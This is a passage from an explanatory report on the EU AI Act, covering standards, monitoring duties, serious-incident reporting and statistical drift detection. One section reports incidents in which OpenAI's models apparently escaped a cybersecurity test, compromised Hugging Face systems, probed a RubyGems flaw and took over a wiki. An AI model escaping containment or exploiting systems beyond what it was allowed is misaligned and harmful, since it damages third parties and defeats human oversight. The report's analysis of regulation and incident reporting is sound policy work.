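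By then CEN-CENELEC had adopted emergency measures. It postponed new projects outside the Commission's request and, as CEN-CENELEC JTC 21's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) reports, asked the committee to have small groups of already active experts finish the drafts. It also allowed a standard to be published without the final vote if the enquiry vote was positive. The committee then deals with the comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A draft in which a trade union had found a serious gap might therefore become a cited standard before the gap was fixed. EN 18286 seems to have gone through the final vote, since its catalogue entry records a formal approval vote that closed in June 2026.

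The European Union postponed the high-risk duties partly because the standards were late. The duties could have started without them, because following a standard is voluntary. But every provider would have had to work out for itself what "appropriate" accuracy meant, and national authorities might have given different answers. This is a reasonable argument for some delay, but the delay also made affected people wait longer for legal protection because a committee in which most of them had no say was behind schedule.

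Further delays to the standards will not automatically postpone the duties again. EN 18286 took about a year to go from enquiry draft to citation. The enquiry draft of the risk-management standard dates from May 2026, so at the same pace that standard could be ready by the middle of 2027. But the German enquiry ended only in November, so autumn 2027 may be more realistic. Providers would then have a few months at most before the duties start for Annex III uses in December 2027.

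Under the Omnibus, a system that meets the cybersecurity requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on digital products, can count as meeting those of the AI Act. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to request further standards to help manufacturers comply with the AI Act and product-safety law together.

### Who decides how much unequal error is tolerable?

The main objection to harmonised standards is that they let technical committees settle questions of rights. Engineers can say how to measure a gap like that between the benefits software's 2% and 20% rates of wrong flags, but testing cannot determine whether a public office may wrongly suspect one group ten times as often as another. A larger test would only make the estimate more precise. If 100 honest claims from people with several employers produced 20 wrong flags, the true rate could plausibly be between 13%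 and 29%, while 200 wrong flags in 1,000 claims would narrow the range to about 18% to 23%.

Critics add that industry dominates the committee. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, in *Bias baked in* (2025), counted 143 members of JTC 21 and found that 55% worked for companies or consultancies and 9% for civil society. A head count is a crude measure of influence, since some members hardly speak and others draft whole chapters. The count may understate the imbalance, because a large company can pay several people to attend working groups for years, while a charity may have one expert with other work to do.

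Outsiders cannot easily check these figures. A civil society organisation complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU bodies, that standards bodies did not have to disclose who worked on the AI standards and did not publish their minutes. It also said the Commission had failed to ensure a balance of interests (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, 2025). According to the Ombudsman, the Commission had replied that participants share the minutes among themselves, but that data protection and copyright prevented wider publication. Copyright seems a weak reason to withhold the names of people who helped write a text with legal effects.

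The law does not require providers to follow a standard, as defenders of the system point out, but the alternative can be expensive. A small supplier may be unable to afford the experts needed to defend its own method, and a provider of biometric systems that does not fully apply standards or the Commission's own specifications must pay a notified body. Most providers will probably use the standards if they can.

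The Commission's review is a better safeguard, because the Commission can refuse to cite a standard that falls short of the Act. Its officials also follow the drafting and can object early. But the Commission badly needs the standards before the duties start, which makes it harder to send one back. The European Ombudsman examined the Commission's role and, after a detailed reply in February 2026, found that the Commission had clarified how it monitored the work and had tried to include different interests. The Ombudsman still wrote that "important issues remain to be addressed".

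JTC 21 has also set up a group to help under-represented interests take part. The group's co-chairs come from ANEC, which represents consumers, and the trade union confederation ETUC. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC says its experts contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. These organisations can argue for changes, but the national standards bodies hold the votes. Giving the final drafting to small groups of experts who were already active also favours organisations that could already afford to take part.

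As a last resort, the Commission can write its own technical rules, called common specifications, which give the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard. Article 41 allows this if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver standards that do not comply with the request, or if the relevant standards do not sufficiently address fundamental rights. A provider that does not follow common specifications must show that its own solution is at least equivalent. In principle, this power answers much of the objection, because the Commission is publicly accountable in a way that JTC 21 is not. But when lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties, they listed common specifications among the things that were late.

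The draft standard on risk management shows that the objection needs some revision. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The industry-heavy committee has therefore left it to the provider, which has an even more direct interest in the answer, to decide whether a tenfold gap in wrong flags is tolerable. The draft contains an annex on setting criteria for interferences with fundamental rights, but this too is informative.

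If the Commission cites the standard in this form, a supplier that follows the procedure might claim the presumption for a limit it chose itself. An authority could reply that the resulting risk is still unacceptable under Article 9, but it would have to prove this without any figure in the law or the standard. Perhaps a committee should not choose that figure. It would be better for the Commission to set limits, or at least a duty to justify large gaps between groups, in common specifications for uses, such as benefits, where the Act mainly protects rights.

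### Two court rulings on the status of standards

The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law, even though private bodies write them. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a building company had used crushed stone from Irish Asphalt under a youth centre in Dublin. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the floors and ceilings cracked. A harmonised standard covered this kind of stone, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret that standard.

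The Court held that it could interpret the standard, because the standard implemented an EU law and had legal effects once the Commission had published its reference. If companies and authorities disagree after a complaint about what EN 18286 requires, a national court can therefore ask the Court of Justice for a binding interpretation. The Court of Justice also held that the presumption that the stone was fit for use did not bind the Irish court when it decided whether the stone was good enough under the sales contract. The case did not settle whether the Court of Justice could strike down a standard.

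*Public.Resource.Org* (2024) concerned public access to harmonised standards. Two non-profits had asked the Commission for copies of four, three on toys and one on the release of nickel. The Commission refused because the standards bodies claim copyright and earn money from selling their texts. The Court ruled that people must be able to find out what the law requires of them and of others, and that this created an overriding public interest in disclosure. It did not abolish copyright in standards or order the Commission to put them all online.

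An advice centre that suspects a supplier of ignoring complaints should therefore be able to obtain EN 18286 without buying it. The ruling is less useful while a committee is still writing a standard, when comments can most easily change it. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the German edition of the risk-management draft from €173.40, although standards bodies often let people read drafts for free during the enquiry.

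### When a cited standard proves inadequate

Providers may rely on a standard for years before it is found to be too weak. The European Union has long allowed objections to standards that do not fully satisfy the law they support. Under the current procedure, a member state or the European Parliament explains the defect to the Commission, which consults a committee of national representatives. The Commission can then keep its citation of the standard, restrict the citation so that part of the standard no longer gives a presumption of conformity, or withdraw it. In 2015, for example, the Commission restricted its citation of a standard for earth-moving machinery because of weaknesses in the rules on what drivers can see from their seat.

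People harmed by a system cannot use this procedure themselves and would have to persuade a government or the Parliament to act for them. Even a complete withdrawal would only remove the presumption, so the provider would have to show in some other way that it meets the requirements. It would not take any AI system off the market.

Authorities can act against a dangerous system before the Commission corrects the standard it followed. Under Article 79, a market surveillance authority can find that a system breaches the Act and order corrective action even if its provider followed a cited standard. The Act lists shortcomings in a standard as a possible cause of the breach, and the Commission must then examine the standard as well. Article 82 also lets authorities act against systems that comply fully with the Act but still endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. If the benefits software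 kept stopping honest people's payments, the authority could require the supplier to remove that risk, even if the software complied with the Act.

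## Monitoring duties and serious-incident reports

A market surveillance authority can order a supplier to remove a danger only if the authority knows about it. The AI Act relies mainly on deployers and providers for this knowledge. The deployer monitors the system in use and informs the provider. The provider combines the information from all its customers and, if the harm is serious enough, reports it to the authority.

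### From the log to the provider

The information comes first from the system's logs. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its life, so that the provider and deployer can spot risks and substantial modifications and monitor its operation. The Act sets minimum log contents, such as the time of each use and the people who checked a match, only for remote biometric identification. Providers of other systems choose what to record. In the invented example, the benefits software might log the claim number, the score, the data used to produce it and the software version.

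Under Articles 19 and 26, the provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and in general for at least six months. Six months is short for harm that builds up slowly. If the volunteer at the advice centre noticed the pattern among cleaners 30 months after the software started, an office that kept only the minimum would have deleted the logs for the first 24. The office would probably still have the case files, but they may not contain the score.

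A log records that the software flagged a claim on a certain day. The office learns whether the claimant was honest only later, after an investigation or an appeal, and records that elsewhere. Article 26(5) therefore requires the deployer to monitor the system and, where relevant, to inform the provider. The deployer bases its monitoring on the provider's instructions, so the provider has a lot of influence over what the deployer looks for. If the provider instructs the office to watch for crashes and error messages, the office can comply without ever counting how many flags were wrong.

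The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 72*, requires the provider to have a monitoring system that "actively and systematically" collects and analyses data on performance throughout the AI system's life, so the provider cannot simply wait for complaints. The provider uses the data to check that the AI system still meets the requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. Where relevant, it also analyses how the system interacts with other AI systems. The provider then includes any new risks, such as the wrong flags that follow late wage reports, in its risk management under Article 9.

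### A template that no longer binds

The provider describes its monitoring in a plan, which is part of the technical documentation and so must exist before release. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template by 2 February 2026, with a list of elements that every plan had to contain. The Omnibus replaced this requirement with guidance, due by 2 September 2027, that will include a non-binding template.

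The European Commission presented the change as giving businesses more flexibility. Systems do differ a great deal. When software that controls a water network fails, the operator will usually notice within hours, whereas a hiring tool can reject good applicants for years without anyone noticing. A single list of elements might suit neither. Banks and manufacturers of medical devices already have monitoring procedures, and Article 72 lets them add the AI elements to those instead of writing a second plan.

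The main argument for uniform monitoring plans is that authorities could use them to compare tools. If one supplier of hiring tools tracks wrongful rejections per thousand applicants and another tracks customer satisfaction, an authority cannot tell from their plans which tool does more harm. With a common format, an employer that uses several tools could send the same figures to every supplier, and a small supplier would know how much monitoring is enough. A binding list would also make it harder to leave out an embarrassing figure, such as the rate of wrong flags among people with several employers.

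A short binding core would probably have been better than either version. It could have required every provider to say which outcomes it collects, how often, and for which groups of people, and left the rest open. The timing has also got worse, because the original deadline fell six months before the duties were due to start, while the new one leaves only three months before December 2027. By then many suppliers will have signed the contracts that determine what data their customers send back.

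### Where the information gets stuck

The provider often cannot see what its system does to people. Article 72 mentions data that deployers "may" provide, but gives the provider no right to demand it. Even the benefits office may not know that a cleaner fell behind with her rent while she went three weeks without a payment.

A supplier can solve part of this problem by contract, for example by requiring each office to report the result of every investigation. Data-protection law may limit how much detail the office can send about individuals, but a quarterly count of wrong flags, broken down by number of employers, would often be enough. Some outcomes can't be observed at all. For example, an employer never finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. Statistical methods for detecting errors have to allow for such gaps.

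The deployer has little reason to report its own mistakes. An office that documents a thousand wrongly stopped payments also creates evidence for a thousand complaints. Even an office that blames the supplier may gain little from proving the supplier at fault. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model this problem mathematically. A supplier first decides how easy its system is to audit and how much to spend on reducing harm. The deployer then decides how closely to monitor the system. Monitoring costs money, so it is worthwhile only if the evidence helps the deployer recover some of its losses, for instance because the deployer can credibly threaten to leave.

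In the model, the share of its losses that a deployer can recover with good evidence is δ/(1 + s), where δ is the share it could recover if switching suppliers were free and s is the cost of switching. If δ is 1, a deployer with a switching cost of 1 can recover half of its losses, and one with a switching cost of 9 only a tenth. The authors then work through an example in which the probability of harm is 0.6 if the supplier does nothing about it:

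| Situation | Deployer's monitoring | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| High switching cost (9), no independent audits | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Low switching cost (1), no independent audits | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Low switching cost (1), strong independent audits | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the last row, the deployer stops monitoring because the audits have pushed the supplier to remove all the harm. These figures follow from assumed costs, so they do not measure any real market. The mechanism is still plausible, because the supplier knows that an office that has retrained its staff and converted ten years of records will not switch suppliers over a bad quarterly report.

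The model is also relevant to the dispute about templates, because the supplier in the model makes its system only as auditable as buyers or certifiers require. This suggests that many providers will leave out whatever the guidance only recommends.

Burnat and Davidson find that incident reports reduce harm, since they give the regulator evidence that does not depend on the supplier's cooperation. The AI Act's reports are only partly independent of the supplier, because the supplier writes the main one. The deployer must also tell the authority about a serious incident, but can do so only if it has monitored the system closely enough to recognise one.

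Neither the provider's monitoring nor the deployer's duty to inform the provider covers the "sensitive operational data" of law-enforcement authorities. This exemption is reasonable because details of a live investigation could expose a suspect or an informant to a private company. But the provider of a face-recognition system most needs to hear about wrong matches, and a police force could describe the circumstances of nearly all of them as operational. A monthly count of matches that officers later rejected would hardly be sensitive, so the exemption should not prevent a force from sharing it.

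### What counts as a serious incident

A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the harms listed in the AI Act. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets "incident or malfunction" broadly, to include misclassifications, large drops in accuracy and even temporary downtime. A system also malfunctions if it performs worse than its technical documentation states.

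The harm must be one that would not, or probably would not, have happened without the incident. An indirect link is enough. A doctor who relies on software's misreading of a scan does not break the link, and neither does a bank that refuses a loan because of a wrong credit score. But the draft excludes harm from a user's "wrong, unexpected use". This exclusion might cover harm caused by the manager who used the benefits score to reopen five-year-old claims, unless the supplier could reasonably have foreseen the misuse.

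| Harm | How the draft guidance reads it | Report due within |
|---|---|---|
| Death | No further test | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health | For example a hospital stay, an impairment (even a temporary one) or a serious psychological illness | 15 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | For example the loss of equipment that takes years to replace, or of records that nobody can restore | 2 days |
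| Breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights | Only a significant interference with rights on a large scale | 15 days |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | For example property that its owner can no longer use as intended, or lasting damage to soil or water | 15 days |
| Any of these, if it is also a "widespread infringement" | Unlawful harm to collective interests in several member states | 2 days |

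Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the periods in the table are outer limits that run from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident. The provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. For a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. A provider that lacks some of the facts may send an incomplete report and complete it later. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) puts the maximum fine for failing to report at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

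The order of the deadlines looks odd, since an unlawful practice in several countries must be reported sooner than a death. Perhaps legislators wanted the other countries to hear of it quickly. A practice can qualify if the same company harms people's collective interests in at least three member states at the same time. The draft gives public health and the functioning of democratic institutions as examples of such interests, so it is unclear whether a hiring tool that discriminates in three countries would count.

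The most disputed part of the definition concerns fundamental rights. The Act requires harm to health, property or the environment to be serious, but it does not use that word for breaches of rights. The draft adds a threshold for these breaches, a significant interference "on a large scale", because authorities might otherwise receive too many reports that require no action. Industry also wants a high threshold. BSA (2025), a software trade association, asked the Commission to focus on genuinely serious harms.

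The large-scale test makes the duty to report considerably narrower than Latham & Watkins suggest. They conclude from the draft's examples, including the refused loan, that the Commission envisages a broad duty. But one wrongly refused loan would not be reportable on its own, even though it has the necessary causal link to the system.

Some reporting threshold is necessary, because a widely used credit model makes thousands of errors. But the guidance's large-scale threshold can miss harm that is spread across many organisations. Suppose 50 benefits offices use the same software and each wrongly stops payments to 20 cleaners a year. That makes 1,000 cases, but no single office sees harm on a large scale, and the supplier, which could add up the cases, may never receive them. It would be better to judge scale by everyone the system affects and to require offices to pass on smaller numbers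 to the supplier. A court might also reject the threshold altogether, because guidance cannot amend the Act.

Several sectors report less under the AI Act because they already report under other laws. Under Article 73, manufacturers of medical devices only have to report breaches of fundamental rights. If an AI scanner misses a tumour, the report goes through the system for medical devices. The same limit applies to Annex III providers with equivalent reporting duties under other laws. According to the draft, these include many operators of energy and water networks. Cars and aircraft are outside Article 73 entirely. The draft still lists machinery among the products that Article 73 covers, although the Omnibus has since moved machinery to the same part of Annex I as cars and aircraft.

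### A clear case and a doubtful one

Suppose an ambulance service starts using newly released software in early 2028 to rank emergency calls, a use that Annex III lists. Assume the software is not a medical device and its supplier has no equivalent reporting duty. On 3 March the software ranks a man's heart attack as a minor complaint. The ambulance takes 50 minutes and the man dies. On 6 March a doctor who reviews the case concludes that the man would probably have survived if a crew had come within ten minutes.

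The ranking was a misclassification, and it probably led to a death. The ambulance service must inform the supplier immediately, which the draft interprets as within 24 hours. If the supplier hears on 7 March, it must report to the authority by 17 March at the latest, even if it does not yet know why the software went wrong. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. But until it has informed the authority, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An engineer who retrains the model to prevent a second death before anyone has informed the authority could therefore break the law by destroying evidence.

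The benefits software is much harder to classify. In the first office it wrongly flags 200 honest claims a year from people with several employers, at a steady rate of about four a week. The draft's examples include a credit system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods, so the Commission evidently accepts that a pattern can be a serious incident without a dramatic event.

The supplier must still decide whether the pattern breaches EU law. Equality law does not protect people on the basis of having several employers. But EU law prohibits ethnic discrimination in social benefits, including indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage without good justification. If most of the cleaners belong to ethnic minorities, the flags may be unlawful. The supplier probably has no data on ethnicity and cannot easily judge the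 office's justification. It must then decide whether 200 people a year is "large scale", a term the draft does not define with a number.

It is also unclear when the 15 days begin. Suppose the volunteer writes to the office in January and the office forwards her letter to the supplier in April. The supplier's own analysis confirms the pattern in July, and a court finds discrimination two years later. The supplier's lawyers might argue that it became aware of a breach only when the court ruled. That reading would defeat the draft's first stated purpose, to give authorities an early warning. July seems the latest defensible start date, and the supplier should at least have begun investigating as soon as it received the letter in April. The final guidance could settle this by stating that a large, unexplained gap between groups is enough for an initial report.

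The office does not have to solve all these problems before it reports a concern. If it has reason to think that using the software as instructed endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 26(5) requires it to inform the provider and the authority and to suspend use, whether or not a serious incident has occurred. This duty may be more useful than serious-incident reporting for discrimination that builds up slowly, provided that someone in the office counts the cases.

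### When the duties bind anyone

The Commission was due to issue its guidance on serious incidents by 2 August 2025. It published a draft on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). No final version appears to have followed. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft after the Omnibus changed the start dates. The draft is also unfinished. For example, it has a blank where it should list further situations in which a deployer may treat the provider as unreachable and report in its place.

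The start dates of these duties are legally unclear. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX of the Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026 and which the Omnibus did not postpone. Market surveillance authorities also received their powers on that date (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026). Read literally, the Act has required providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents since then.

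But the Omnibus did postpone Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. Until it applies, no system is legally in the class whose providers must report. The requirements against which Article 72 makes providers check their systems do not apply yet either. Latvijas Banka accordingly tells firms that incident reporting starts with the other high-risk duties, in December 2027 or August 2028. This is the more sensible interpretation, since there would be little point in requiring providers to report breaches of rules that do not yet apply. An authority that disagreed could argue that Article 6 already shows which systems will be high-risk, but it would have difficulty fining anyone on that basis.

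Other laws still apply in the meantime. An office that leaks claimants' personal data generally has to notify the data-protection authority, financial firms must report major IT failures, and medical device manufacturers must report serious incidents under device law. None of these duties would make the benefits supplier report that its software flags cleaners. Even after December 2027, the exemption for systems already on the market could spare the supplier from having to report this until 2030. Authorities will therefore probably receive few reports in 2028, and they should not take this as a sign that the systems are safe.

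### OpenAI's report of the Hugging Face incident

The separate rules for general-purpose models have already produced reports, and disagreement about what is reportable. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a cybersecurity test and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI informed the AI Office, and Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the incident reportable but warn that future ones may not be. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, in which outside researchers say its agents looked for a way to exploit a flaw in the software registry RubyGems. OpenAI said it could not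 confirm the researchers' account. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says the Commission confirmed a report about a German wiki that OpenAI's agents had taken over, but nobody has explained which obligation it fell under. The code of practice that OpenAI signed sets deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for several kinds of serious harm, but no clear deadline for a model that misbehaves without demonstrable harm. It is also uncertain whether the duty covers unreleased models, such as the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. A company that has to resolve these doubts itself can easily decide it has nothing to report. In the July incident, Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own and, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, disclosed it publicly five days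 before OpenAI did.

### How much goes unreported

Decades of experience with incident reports for medical devices are not encouraging. In 1986 the US General Accounting Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, found that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA, and that hospitals were less likely to report serious problems than minor ones. At the time only manufacturers had to report. Congress extended the duty to hospitals in 1990, so the figure is weak evidence about reporting today, but it shows how little an authority may hear if it depends on users to volunteer information.

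US manufacturers generally have 30 days to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. In a 2025 *BMJ* study, Everhart and colleagues checked the dates on about 4.4 million first reports that manufacturers sent between late 2019 and the end of 2022. About 71% arrived on time, 9% took more than six months, and about 15% had missing or invalid dates. Three companies accounted for more than half of the late reports. The study included only reports that eventually arrived, so it cannot show how many incidents manufacturers never reported.

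Under-reporting will probably be worse for many Annex III systems, because the people they harm often cannot tell that software was involved. AI systems can record every decision automatically, but someone has to compare those records with what happened to the people concerned.

Patchy reporting also makes careful suppliers look bad. Suppose one supplier monitors its software well and reports 30 of its 40 serious incidents, while another hardly monitors its software and reports 5 of 200. An authority that only counts reports will see the first supplier as six times worse, although the second has caused five times as many incidents. The authority would do better to compare reports with the number of decisions each system makes, and to inspect any large supplier that never reports an incident.

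Incident reports also have to lead to action. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) notes that incident reporting in healthcare works best when it is linked to standardised corrective actions. A benefits office that reports twenty wrong flags and gets no response will probably stop reporting them.

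## How errors and unequal treatment are detected in a system in use

To find wrong flags, a benefits office or its supplier has to compare the software's predictions with the true outcomes, separately for groups such as people with several employers. Article 15 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to perform consistently throughout its life. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, add that the provider must document the accuracy it expects, overall and for relevant groups. Plans for checking accuracy after release may be rare. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a review that found surveillance plans for only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA.

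### What can change after release

| What changes | Example in the benefits office | Visible without true outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs | More claims arrive with late wage reports | Yes |
| How often the outcome occurs | Fraud becomes rarer | No, though a change in the share of flagged claims may hint at it |
| The link between inputs and outcomes | Late wages used to suggest hidden income, but now only reflect the employer's payroll format | No |

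When fraud becomes less common, a fraud-detection system's flags can become less reliable even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose the system flags 80% of fraudulent claims and 3.8% of honest ones. If 500 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, it flags 400 fraudulent claims and 361 honest ones, so 47% of flagged claims are honest. If only 200 are fraudulent, it flags 160 fraudulent claims and 372 honest ones, so 70% of flagged claims are honest.

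Checking a system's inputs takes few resources and gives immediate results, but *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of monitoring methods, notes that a shift in the data does not always affect performance. Input checks can also miss a decline in performance. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated the decline of a mental-health classifier with 22 inputs. Standard comparisons of the inputs raised only sporadic alerts, which were unrelated to the size of the drift and appeared even before it began. A detector that tracked the share of correct positive predictions raised an alarm soon after the decline started, but only if it received the true outcomes immediately. With delays of months to years, which are realistic in mental health, it raised no alarm before the simulation ended.

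### The population stability index

The usual tool for spotting a change in inputs is the population stability index (PSI), which is especially common in finance. It sorts cases into bins and compares each bin's current share of cases (a, for actual) with its share in a reference period (e, for expected):

PSI = Σ (a − e) · ln(a/e)

Suppose 70% of claims used to arrive with all wages reported on time, 20% with one late report and 10% with several. After employers adopt a new payroll format, the shares are 55%, 30% and 15%. The three groups contribute 0.036, 0.041 and 0.020 to the population stability index (PSI), for a total of 0.097.

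*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the usual reading, in which a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and a value of 0.25 or more means a substantial one. An office that followed this rule would ignore the new format, even though the share of claims with late wages has risen from 30% to 45%. The cut-offs also vary. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, treats any value above 0.2 as significant.

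*Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) points out that fixed cut-offs also ignore the number of cases. If nothing has changed, the PSI multiplied by nm/(n + m) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with r − 1 degrees of freedom, where n and m are the numbers of cases in the two periods and r is the number of bins. With three bins and 50 claims in each period, chance alone pushes the PSI above 0.1 nearly three times in ten. With 10,000 claims in the reference period and 1,000 in the new one, a PSI above about 0.007 is statistically significant at the 5% level. With a threshold that low, the office would detect the new payroll format but also many shifts too small to matter, so it would still have to judge whether a shift affects decisions.

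Rare categories can distort the PSI. A bin that grows from 0.1% to 3% of claims adds 0.099 by itself, more than the entire payroll change. A bin that is empty in only one of the periods makes the PSI infinite. According to *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025), a related measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, avoids such extreme values because it has an upper limit, but it is less sensitive to real shifts.

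### Adding up small errors

Once an office learns which flags were wrong, it can monitor the errors directly. Normal weekly variation can hide a small but lasting rise, so a cumulative-sum chart adds up the excess from week to week:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k), with an alarm when S(t) reaches h

Here x(t) is how many standard deviations this week's error count is above the normal level, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum never falls below zero, so a run of good weeks cannot offset later bad ones.

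Suppose a large office normally finds 16 wrong flags a week, with a standard deviation of 4, and sets k at 0.5 and h at 4. After a fault develops, it finds 18, 22, 19, 24, 17, 23 and 22 over seven weeks. The sum for each week is 0, 1, 1.25, 2.75, 2.5, 3.75 and 4.75. It passes h and triggers the alarm in the seventh week, although no single week was more than two standard deviations above normal.

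A lower alarm level finds problems sooner but causes more false alarms. These averages are for a lasting rise from 16 to 20 wrong flags a week, if the weekly counts are independent and roughly follow a normal distribution:

| Alarm level h | Average time until a false alarm | Average delay in detecting the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 years | 6.4 weeks |
| 4 | 6.4 years | 8.4 weeks |
| 5 | 18 years | 10.4 weeks |

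At h = 4, a single chart produces about one false alarm in six years. A supplier that monitors four groups of claimants in each of 50 offices needs 200 charts, which together would produce about 31 false alarms a year. Raising h to 5 would reduce this to 11, but each real fault would continue for another two weeks and lead to about eight more wrong flags in the office concerned.

The alarm level for a drift monitor is hard to choose in advance. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) explains that the reference data contain no drift by definition, so developers cannot use them to test which level would catch it. The study used the state of emergency that Massachusetts declared on 10 March 2020 as a stand-in for the start of drift. Its monitor analysed scans in 30-day windows and missed drift in 27 of the 479 windows after that date. All 27 were among the first 30 windows,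 because these still contained many scans from before the emergency.

### Why unequal errors take so long to find

Suppose the share of honest claims that the software wrongly flags rises from 10% to 15% in a small group of claimants. The office wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise (the power of the test) and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number of cases it needs in each period is approximately:

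n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power, and p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. This gives 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680 cases with known outcomes from before the rise and another 680 from after it. If the group has 20 such cases a month, the second sample takes 34 months to collect. By then the software has wrongly flagged about 34 more people in the group than it would have at the old rate.

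The office would be unlikely to notice the rise from its overall error rate. The rise adds 12 wrong flags a year, so in an office with 10,000 honest claims the rate goes from 3.8% to 3.92%.

A cumulative-sum chart for the group could detect the rise in about ten months on average, with a false alarm about once a decade, because it uses each month's data immediately and treats the old rate as known. Pooling data across offices can make detection even faster. If 50 offices each have 20 cases a month and the same rise, together they collect 680 cases in about three weeks.

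Checking many groups also makes false alarms more likely. An office that runs independent tests on 20 groups at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing has changed in any group. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* recommends the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows and so limits the expected share of alarms that are false.

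A monitoring plan can be detailed and still have too little data to detect unequal error rates. *SMART*, a 2026 proposal for documenting clinical AI, includes an example plan with quarterly checks on each subgroup and fixed triggers for revalidating the model. But a subgroup with 20 known outcomes a month has only 60 in a quarter, too few to reliably distinguish an error rate of 15% from one of 10%.

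### Outcomes that arrive late

All these calculations assume that the office soon learns who was honest. If investigations and appeals take a year, the results describe the software as it was a year earlier. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls the wait a "blind period", during which an organisation has to rely on indirect evidence.

One common method, confidence-based performance estimation, estimates errors from the system's own probabilities. If the software gives 100 flagged claims an average fraud probability of 80%, the method estimates that 20 of the flags are wrong. This works as long as the probabilities are right. If the new payroll format means that only 60% of such claims are fraudulent, 40 flags are wrong, but the estimate is still 20. The method therefore tends to overestimate performance when the link between inputs and outcomes changes. Input checks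 cannot detect this change either.

Another approach is to get provisional outcomes from existing documents. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes a system by Coombs and colleagues in which a language model extracts diagnoses from anonymised radiology reports and compares them with the results of an imaging AI. Hospital staff inspect the disagreements and feed the confirmed outcomes back into the monitoring. But the language model makes mistakes too. If the imaging AI gets 4% of yes-or-no diagnoses wrong and the language model independently misreads 5% of the reports, about 8.6% of the diagnoses will appear wrong, more than twice the true rate.

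The benefits office would probably do best to use such estimates as an early warning and check them against a small random sample of new flags, which investigators resolve before other flags. The sample has to be random because the cases investigators would otherwise finish first are likely to be the easy ones.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

A bank can count its bad loans, but it never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid. If its credit score underestimates how likely members of a group are to repay, the bank lends little to that group and so gathers little evidence of the error.

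*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* lists several substitutes for missing outcomes, such as the system's uncertainty or its disagreement with a second model. These can identify doubtful cases, but they cannot show what would have happened to the people the bank refused. A second model trained on data from the same borrowers may also make the same errors as the first.

Making exceptions at random gives more direct evidence. The bank could lend small sums to a few randomly chosen applicants whom it would normally reject. If 15 out of 20 repay, the true share of the rejected group who would repay is probably between 51% and 91%. That range is wide, but it would show that the bank is turning away many good borrowers. The bank has to accept some losses, and lending to people who cannot repay may harm them. Random exceptions would be unacceptable where a wrong decision could kill someone, as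 in ranking emergency calls. The benefits office can more easily check for fraud that its software misses by investigating a random sample of unflagged claims, as long as it keeps paying those claimants in the meantime.

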